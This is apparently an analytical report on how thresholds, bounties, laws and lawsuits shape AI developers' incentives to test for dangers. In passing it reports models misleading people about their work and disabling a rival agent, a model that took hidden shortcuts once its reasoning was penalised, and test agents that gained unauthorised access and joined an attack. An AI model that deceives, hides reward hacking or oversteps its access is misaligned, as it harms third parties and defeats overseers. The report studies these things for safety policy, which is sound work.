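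The alert threshold is a clever kind of intermediate sanction because much of the response to middling evidence is more testing. It doesn't penalize the company much for a worrying result, so testers have less reason to avoid finding one. But if the model is already dangerous, safeguards may arrive late while the extra testing goes on. Anthropic's old rule and OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent put the safeguards first, which protects the public sooner but removes the most obvious reason to find out whether the model is in fact dangerous. The companies have not published how much time or money they spent on testing before and after each decision, so outsiders can't directly compare how the rules affected search effort.

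### Would the tests find a higher risk?

Anthropic's risk ratings rose in the first reports after the change. Its February 2026 report rated the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "very low". According to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia's article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the August report raised it to "low". In controlled tests, the company's Mythos 5 model had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a rival AI agent. Karnofsky's argument implies such a rise, but the models had also become more capable, so the rating might have risen under the old policy too.

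Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its assessment could be wrong. For instance, models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or may recognise more often that they are being tested. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

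That last doubt affects how much a clean result should reassure readers. In the earlier example, finding nothing lowers a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous to 5% if the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but only to about 16% if it catches 30%. Readers learn very little from the second result, even if the company spent heavily on the test and reported it honestly.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

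METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, drew on much more non-public data. Anthropic could still redact that material, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

Measured progress is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, one way a model can cross it is if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The post quotes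 METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the threshold as already crossed. Anthropic had revised its definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that a steady rate of progress wouldn't count even if AI tools were all that kept it from slowing.

Crossing this threshold no longer commits the company to a pause, yet people still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Some of the ambiguity that Karnofsky blamed on the old penalty therefore comes from the difficulty of measurement. Declaring the threshold crossed also still has a consequence, because Anthropic must then obtain an outside review if it has redacted much of the report. Anthropic normally decides for itself whether its models have crossed the threshold, but its decision matters less because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review.

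Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find things it had missed. METR (2026) expected the company to amend its February report after an earlier review. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyberattack tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed.

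Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No capability threshold required any of this, and the company kept looking after the first three disclosures. The fourth incident suggests that the first search was too narrow, and that the company might not have noticed if an outsider hadn't wanted to see the files.

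### A penalty that hid the evidence

Much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Testers look there for signs that the model is taking shortcuts, such as passing an automated check without doing the task. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally damaged this source of evidence.

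In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. This drop was misleading, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. OpenAI researchers had earlier penalised a model's reasoning on purpose, and that model also learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

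Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning may discourage it from taking shortcuts, but it also discourages it from writing about them, which does nothing to improve the work. Testers who rely on the reasoning can then search as hard as before and find less. A company that fined employees for what they wrote in their reports would have much the same problem, though employees would conceal things on purpose, while training can have this effect without any intent to conceal.

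Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google gives up a direct way of discouraging bad behaviour to keep a record of it. Regulators make a similar trade when they reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Unlike regulators, a developer can compare the reasoning with the work to check how much its penalty is hiding.

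## How do bounty payments steer red-teamers and bug hunters?

METR helped Anthropic find an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. Many companies pay outsiders for similar help through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for reports of security flaws in their systems. Several AI developers now also run bounties for red-teamers who can get past a model's safeguards.

Bounties give searchers a graded response, with payments that rise with the severity of a finding and how well the finder proves it. Until July 2024, Google offered $31,337 for a flaw that let an attacker run code on the servers behind its main applications, and $100 for one that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser on a low-priority site (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). Google's reviewers then adjust the amount for the quality of the report and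 how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Bounty programs usually pay nothing for weak evidence. Under the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic doesn't pay for a flaw that it can't reproduce from the report, and it can reject theoretical reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners. Bounty hunters therefore gain less from false accusations than the tax examiner on commission in the first section. They also have no control over how many flaws a company's engineers create, unlike inspectors paid by the number of detections, who may let violations continue so that they have more to catch.

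### What an hour of searching pays

Suppose an expert who spends 100 hours attacking an AI model has a 10% chance of finding a complete break, a method that defeats the safeguards on every test question. In 20 hours, the expert has a 50% chance of finding a partial break, which works on only some questions. A less experienced hunter has a 1% chance of finding a complete break in 100 hours and a 30% chance of finding a partial break in 20 hours. Both could earn $20 an hour elsewhere.

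If the prize for a complete break is $25,000, the expert earns an average of 0.10 × $25,000 / 100 = $25 an hour looking for one. If the prize for a partial break is $1,500, the expert earns an average of 0.50 × $1,500 / 20 = $37.50 an hour looking for that instead.

| Prizes | Expert, complete | Expert, partial | Less experienced, complete | Less experienced, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 complete only | $25 | $0 | $2.50 | $0 |
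| $25,000 complete, $1,500 partial | $25 | $37.50 | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| $50,000 complete only | $50 | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| $50,000 complete, $1,500 partial | $50 | $37.50 | $5 | $22.50 |

When the company pays only for complete breaks, the expert looks for them, the less experienced hunter stays away, and nobody looks for partial breaks. Adding a $1,500 prize for partial breaks to the $25,000 prize for complete ones brings in the less experienced hunter, but it also draws the expert away from complete breaks, so nobody looks for those. The two prizes in the last row lead to searches for both kinds of break.

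With a top prize of $25,000, no partial prize can get the less experienced hunter to take part and also keep the expert working toward the top prize. The less experienced hunter needs at least $1,333 to take part, but the expert switches to partial breaks once they pay more than $1,000. The top prize has to be above about $33,300 for a partial prize to do both.

The expert may also find partial breaks while looking for a complete one. If every failed 100-hour search turned up one partial break, the long search would pay an average of $38.50 an hour with prizes of $25,000 for a complete break and $1,500 for a partial one, and the expert would go back to it.

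Some bounties pay only the first person to succeed. If ten equally able experts each spend 100 hours on the $25,000 prize, each one's chance of winning falls from 10% when working alone to about 6.5%. The search then pays about $16 an hour on average, which is less than they could earn elsewhere, so some will drop out.

A hunter may also prefer not to report a partial break, because the company will fix it. Suppose that a partial break raises the hunter's chance of finding a complete one in the next 100 hours from 10% to 30%. If the top prize is $25,000, reporting the partial break costs the hunter 0.20 × $25,000 = $5,000 on average, so a $1,500 prize for it isn't enough. Raising the top prize to $50,000 doubles that cost. A company that relies on one large prize may therefore learn about its smaller weaknesses late or not at all.

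### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The rewards had not changed much since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the vulnerabilities that outsiders found in the 18 months before the change with those they found in the six months after it. The data cover more than 900 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. For comparison, they used two smaller Google programmes whose price lists stayed the same.

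| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities per month | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Of those, in the most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Of those, with reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Average reward, all vulnerabilities | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Average reward, most sensitive systems | $7,417 | $16,626 |

The total number of findings rose by 37% while the average reward rose by 177%. The ratio of the two increases, called the elasticity, is about 0.2, so doubling the reward goes with roughly 20% more findings. The elasticity is about 7 for the most sensitive systems and about 2 for exceptional reports. The estimate of 7 is very rough because it rests on about six findings before the change in rewards and 20 after, and its plausible range is 2 to 32.

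The rewards may not have caused the increase in the total. The monthly average clearly rose, but neither a sudden jump nor a change of trend in July 2024 is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Google also split off a separate programme for its cloud products that October, and when Wang and colleagues leave out cloud vulnerabilities, the total no longer rises. The increases in the most sensitive systems and in exceptional reports remain. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of vulnerability.

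There is therefore better evidence that the new rewards redirected search than that they increased it. Vulnerabilities found in Google's ordinary applications fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, and from roughly ten a month to seven, even though rewards for them also rose, with the top reward going from $31,337 to $75,000. Hunters seem to have responded to the relative rewards for different targets, as the expert in the example does. But the share of findings in the lowest-priority applications did not fall, even though rewards there barely changed. Google's new price list also defined its categories differently, so some of the shift may come from how reviewers sorted the reports.

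Hunters who had taken part before July 2024 were the main source of the extra findings in sensitive systems. Newcomers accounted for much of the increase in total findings. Their number did not rise noticeably, but a few were very productive.

Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bounty hunter. Professionals earn part of their living from this work and go where it pays, while incidental hunters report flaws they happen to notice. A bounty has to pay incidental hunters enough to write up a report, but raising it further makes little difference to them. Wang and colleagues think the established professionals may always have been able to find serious flaws and now had enough reason to look.

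The study counts findings rather than hours, so someone who searched for months and found nothing does not appear in the data. Hunters may also have moved their hours to Google from other companies' programmes. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws. The monthly number of findings in the most sensitive systems tapered off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for finding bugs had spread, which makes the later figures hard to interpret.

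Few other measurements exist. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, who varied the bonuses they paid to online crowdworkers. Larger bonuses worked if people believed that trying harder would improve their results. The less experienced hunter in the example has little reason to believe that trying harder would lead to a complete break, however large the prize.

Google's spending has continued to rise, from $11.8 million paid to 660 researchers in 2024 to $17.1 million paid to 747 in 2025, according to the German technology site heise online. The average payment per person rose from about $17,900 to $22,900, but nobody has separated the effect of higher rewards from the effects of better tools and new products.

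### Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

AI developers pay most for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give harmful answers to a wide range of questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new one in an early programme that tested safeguards before their public release. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a higher maximum of $25,000. Anthropic began with hunters from the earlier programme and asked for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work contributed to its testing of the ASL-3 safeguards described in the previous section.

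Anthropic had good reason to value universal jailbreaks far more than partial ones. Its scaling policy at the time required certain evidence before a release. A universal jailbreak would directly contradict that evidence, whereas a trick that works on one question might not change the company's decision.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current version, which runs all year, covers only biological threats, and offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Payment rises with the detail and accuracy of the model's harmful answers. A hunter might therefore earn something for a jailbreak that gets vague answers to every question, but would earn nothing for one that gets excellent answers to a single question. Anthropic has sole discretion over what qualifies.

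OpenAI's bounty has moved towards one large prize. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize, reduced the questions to five and listed no fixed second prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

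OpenAI has said throughout that it may pay smaller amounts for partial success at its discretion. Hunters can't easily plan around such awards. If the hunters in the example thought they had only a 50% chance of receiving the $1,500 for a partial break, the expert would expect to earn $18.75 an hour looking for one, and the less experienced hunter $11.25. Neither would look for partial breaks on purpose. OpenAI would mostly hear about the ones that hunters found while trying for the top prize and chose to report.

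OpenAI also started a public programme in March for narrower problems. It pays for cases in which an attacker's text takes control of a user's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and makes it do harm or leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least half the time. According to the news aggregator Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the maximum reward is $7,500, for serious and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them.

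The 50% requirement excludes attacks that matter. An attack that works 30% of the time earns no bounty, yet an attacker who tried it on 1,000 users would succeed against about 300 of them. The requirement gives a hunter who has reached 30% a strong reason to keep working towards 50%, but no reason to go further unless the reward also rises with reliability.

Google's bounty programme for its AI products, which opened in October 2025, doesn't pay for jailbreaks, prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model) or alignment problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that Google still encourages people to report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum reward than SecurityWeek, perhaps because it includes bonuses.

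| Programme | Complete break of the safeguards | Partial finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Up to $35,000 each | Nothing for jailbreaks that aren't universal |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Smaller award at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, safety | Not covered | Up to $7,500 for other problems, such as hijacked agents |
| Google, AI products | Nothing | Nothing for jailbreaks, but up to $20,000 or $30,000 for other flaws |

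Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that the company's earlier rewards for flaws in generative AI products drew more than 140 submissions in the first year. About one in six led to a fix, much the same rate as in Google's other programmes. The company paid out more than $50,000, or roughly $2,000 for each report that led to a fix.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a disagreement between Anthropic and a security start-up called Cathedral showed how hard it can be to agree on what a finding is worth. Cathedral's founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, and the company sells cybersecurity tools to the American government and to businesses. Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's security bounty, which is separate from its jailbreak bounty.

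*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, draws on the Washington Post to summarise the accounts of Anthropic and the AI startup Cathedral. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to business software from other suppliers, which Cathedral's AI agents broke into within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models.

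The companies agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about how serious it was. Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations, which "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It said the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems containing some customers' contact details, but not its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

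Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic's May rules, which may have changed by October, help explain how such a dispute can arise. Hunters must supply a working proof but must not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. They should avoid reading any data and must report any they read by accident. A hunter who stops once the flaw is proven obeys the rules but can't show how much it exposes, which is often what makes a flaw severe. One who goes further has a stronger case for a large reward but may be breaking the rules, which can also void Anthropic's promise not to take legal action.

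Cathedral and Anthropic each stood to gain from their own account of the intrusion. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral and that investors valued it at $1.4 billion, so a dramatic finding was worth far more to it as publicity than as a bounty. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to want the intrusion to look small.

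Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral on the seriousness of the flaw but doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. TechRadar could not establish whether Anthropic would pay a bounty.

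### Flaws that nobody pays to find

The bounty probably gave Cathedral little reason to look where it did. Under the May rules, a flaw that an outside supplier fixes in coordination with Anthropic earns $100, and only at Anthropic's discretion. For a hunter who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, even a guaranteed find would be worth at most five hours' work. Cathedral had other reasons to search, and a foreign intelligence service would too.

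The same rules exclude attacks that trick employees into giving access, compromises involving an insider and physical break-ins. These exclusions are sensible, since the company doesn't want strangers deceiving its staff. But real attackers use such methods, and the company can't judge from the number of bounty reports how well it would withstand them.

A lack of reports is hard to interpret, even for flaws that a bounty covers. Like a clean result from a developer's own tests, it is reassuring only if the search was likely to find a weakness. If the prize is too small to attract anyone, the company receives no reports and learns nothing about the safeguard.

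Anthropic gives the hunters it accepts a free account for testing its latest safeguards, so it can presumably see how much effort they make. Outsiders can't, because participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the jailbreaks, the test questions and almost everything else about the programme. OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar condition. If companies published the hours that hunters spent on each type of attack, an unclaimed prize would be much easier to interpret, and they could do so without revealing any of the attacks.

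## Do AI laws and lawsuits encourage or discourage looking?

Bounties and voluntary thresholds let AI developers decide how hard to look for dangers in their own models. Several governments have now passed laws that limit that freedom. Some of the duties in these laws apply to every developer above a certain size, whether or not it looks. Others apply only once a developer finds something, so a company that doesn't look may never owe them. Arlen saw the same weakness in corporate criminal liability.

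### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to the law's text in the AGORA archive (*California SB 53*, 2025), these large developers must each publish a framework that explains how they test for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. For each new model, they must also summarise the results of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure to follow its own framework.

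SB 53 therefore makes voluntary thresholds enforceable, but developers still write them. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, but the law doesn't set how many tests the developer must run or how thorough they must be. A company that runs four of the five demanding tests it promised breaks the law, even though it tested more than a company that complied by promising and running one quick test. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious legal department has some reason to promise less, although anyone can compare the company's framework with those of its competitors.

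The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so red-teamers can try hard to make a model deceive them without creating anything to report. The same behaviour in the records of ordinary use could be reportable, so the exemption helps deliberate tests more than routine monitoring. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that never reads those records has no deadline for reporting incidents in them.

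The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. The main difference for search effort is how strong the evidence must be to start the reporting deadline. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred.

Suppose a monitoring alert indicates a 60% chance that an incident occurred, and another week of checking would settle the matter. If "discovering" an incident means being sure of it, a developer under California's rule could stop checking at 60% and not have to report. Under New York's rule, if 60% is enough for a reasonable belief, the developer already has to report, so it gains nothing by stopping, and further checks might show that no incident occurred. New York's wording gives developers more reason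 to keep investigating after an alert, but it also makes alerts more burdensome, and neither law requires developers to install the monitoring that would produce them.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to need one, whichever is later. The auditor must see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

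Not having an audit is a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. This is close to the duty to look that Arlen and Kraakman recommended. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous. An auditor should notice if a company skipped a test it had promised, but has little to check if the company made few promises.

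The fines are also small for companies of this size. Suppose that admitting to an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and that a hidden incident has a 50% chance of coming out. A first fine of $1 million adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws to make reporting less costly. A developer that stays silent may also face lawsuits or a further fine for misleading the public.

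### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. A developer that doesn't test its model breaks the law, regardless of what testing would have found. The law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

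The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents, get access to a model to run its own evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access to a model or gives misleading information. A developer with no test records could truthfully tell the Commission that it has none, but this would reveal the missing tests.

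A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as operational guidance for developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models and must give those evaluators adequate access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become a loophole if a company offers terms that few evaluators would accept.

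When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code. This resembles the discounts for companies that look for their own violations, except that the developer gets credit for promising to do something rather than for having done it.

| Law | Finding that triggers a report | Highest fine | Can a developer avoid the duty by not looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
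| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation | Mostly, if its framework promises little |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly, but not by stopping after an alert |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | Not the yearly audit, from 2028 |
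| EU AI Act | Serious incident, within two days in the most urgent cases under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No, because testing is a duty |

The two-day deadline applies to incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The table describes the rules as written. There is little record of enforcement for frontier models because the European enforcement powers are four months old and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027.

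### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, an older and narrower law, gives some idea of what may happen. Since July 2023, the city has enforced it on employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

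Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

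Posting no audit was also safer for employers, because an audit that found bias could help a rejected applicant sue. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of use counts separately, so a full year could in theory cost about $550,000. That would be a serious penalty, but employers did not expect to pay it.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) explains why few employers would look for bias in their hiring tools. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints and received two in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know is being used, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at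 the same companies.

The new AI laws should avoid part of this problem because they cover only a few well-known companies. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers, so anyone will be able to see which companies on the Illinois list have no audit. But AI developers still judge for themselves whether an event was a critical safety incident, just as employers judge whether a tool counts, and outsiders won't see the events they leave out.

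### When test results become evidence

Companies also worry that their records will be used against them in court. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. In the advice's example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, thinking this helps the company, but the email later helps the other side in court. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which Ford lost after a fire in one of its cars, as a case in which a company's internal discussion of risks counted against it. They conclude that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires those records.

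Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators, most of which would require developers to document their work. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, report incidents, report on their own risk assessments and have outsiders carry out more. Authorities would see the full documents, with redacted versions made public. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. The goal that most directly addresses the fear of lawsuits would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. A company with thin files would then look worse than its competitors, so keeping no records would no longer be the safe choice. In February 2025, neither the EU nor any of the six countries they reviewed had adopted this goal.

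They also answer the objection that such records could lead to heavier regulation and liability later. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, as evidence is meant to. This is a good reply to a legislator, but it does less to reassure a company deciding whether to run a test, because the company is worried about producing persuasive evidence. Requiring a report on a test also doesn't make the test thorough.

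Other writers think the fear of records is overdone. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that an AI developer that causes harm is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Testing a model and fixing the problems found is evidence of care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make a similar argument based on other dangerous industries, citing research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability.

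The two sides are partly describing different companies, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a 20% chance that a flaw left in place leads to a lawsuit over $500 million of harm. A test finds the flaw 80% of the time. A court is 90% likely to find negligence if the developer found the flaw and ignored it, and 10% likely if the test missed it. It is less certain how a court would treat a developer that never tested, so the table gives the expected cost for two possibilities, excluding the cost of the test.

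| Developer's choice | Court blames 30% of developers that didn't test | Court blames 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw for $20 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw for $60 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw | $7.4 million | $7.4 million |

If a repair costs $20 million, testing and fixing is the cheapest choice in both columns, and the records do the company no harm. If it costs $60 million, not testing is cheapest where courts are lenient, but stricter courts would make testing worthwhile again. The warning against written records therefore makes the most sense for companies that expect to find problems they won't want to fix, in places where courts are lenient toward companies that didn't know.

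Courts may soon stop excusing AI companies that don't test for dangerous capabilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and such testing is becoming standard practice among the leading developers. A company may be negligent even if its competitors are just as careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

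Knowledge can still count against a company in another way. A developer is usually not liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen, including some misuse by criminals. When developers warn that their models could help criminals, they make it easier to argue that the misuse was foreseeable. That argument applies to all developers, including those that gave no warning, so keeping quiet protects a company less than it might seem.

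Lawsuits give developers less reason to look for the worst dangers. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe that costs a hundred times its value threatens it no more than one that costs just enough to bankrupt it. Victims may also be unable to prove which model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore think that lawsuits should supplement regulation, not replace it.

### Investigations in 2026

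American authorities can also demand an AI developer's internal safety records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

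The FTC didn't need a new AI law to issue the subpoenas, because it is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A developer therefore can't assume its safety records will stay private, even where it has no duty to publish them. The subpoenas don't show how the agency will use the records, or whether a company that kept detailed records will fare worse than one that kept few.

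In November, California sued OpenAI over an incident during a safety test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

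The suit could make developers more nervous about testing dangerous skills, though the state objects to weak safeguards, not the testing. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined almost the same case, in which a computer worm escapes from a company's tests and damages other people's machines. Liability for such escapes gives a developer a reason to isolate its tests properly. A company that skipped the tests and released the agents anyway could face a worse claim later.

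METR's role is more troubling for search effort. As an outside evaluator, it established a good deal about what went wrong, and its findings were public three months before the state sued. Another developer in OpenAI's position may hesitate to let an evaluator in. So far this is only a fear. Neither the subpoenas nor the lawsuit shows that any developer has tested less or written less down, though a developer that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

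### Who chooses the referee?

Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial stake in the other. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, and few companies are large enough to need such an audit, so each client matters a lot to an auditor. Illinois has not adopted the random assignment, central payment or back-checks that helped make Gujarat's environmental auditors more honest. The law also fines only developers, not auditors that miss serious problems.

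LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay from a legal research institute, makes the same objection to a wider group of proposals, in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private "independent verification organisations" that compete to certify developers. Supporters such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. LawAI replies that a verifier competing for developers' business has a financial reason to be lenient.

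Connecticut has gone furthest with the idea. A law passed in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate would help a developer in court without protecting it completely, which gives developers a reason to look for the verifier most likely to grant one. The department could refuse to approve a lax verifier, but it may struggle to spot one, because catastrophes are rare and a poor inspection usually has no visible result. A similar Californian bill, which offered developers protection from lawsuits, failed this year.

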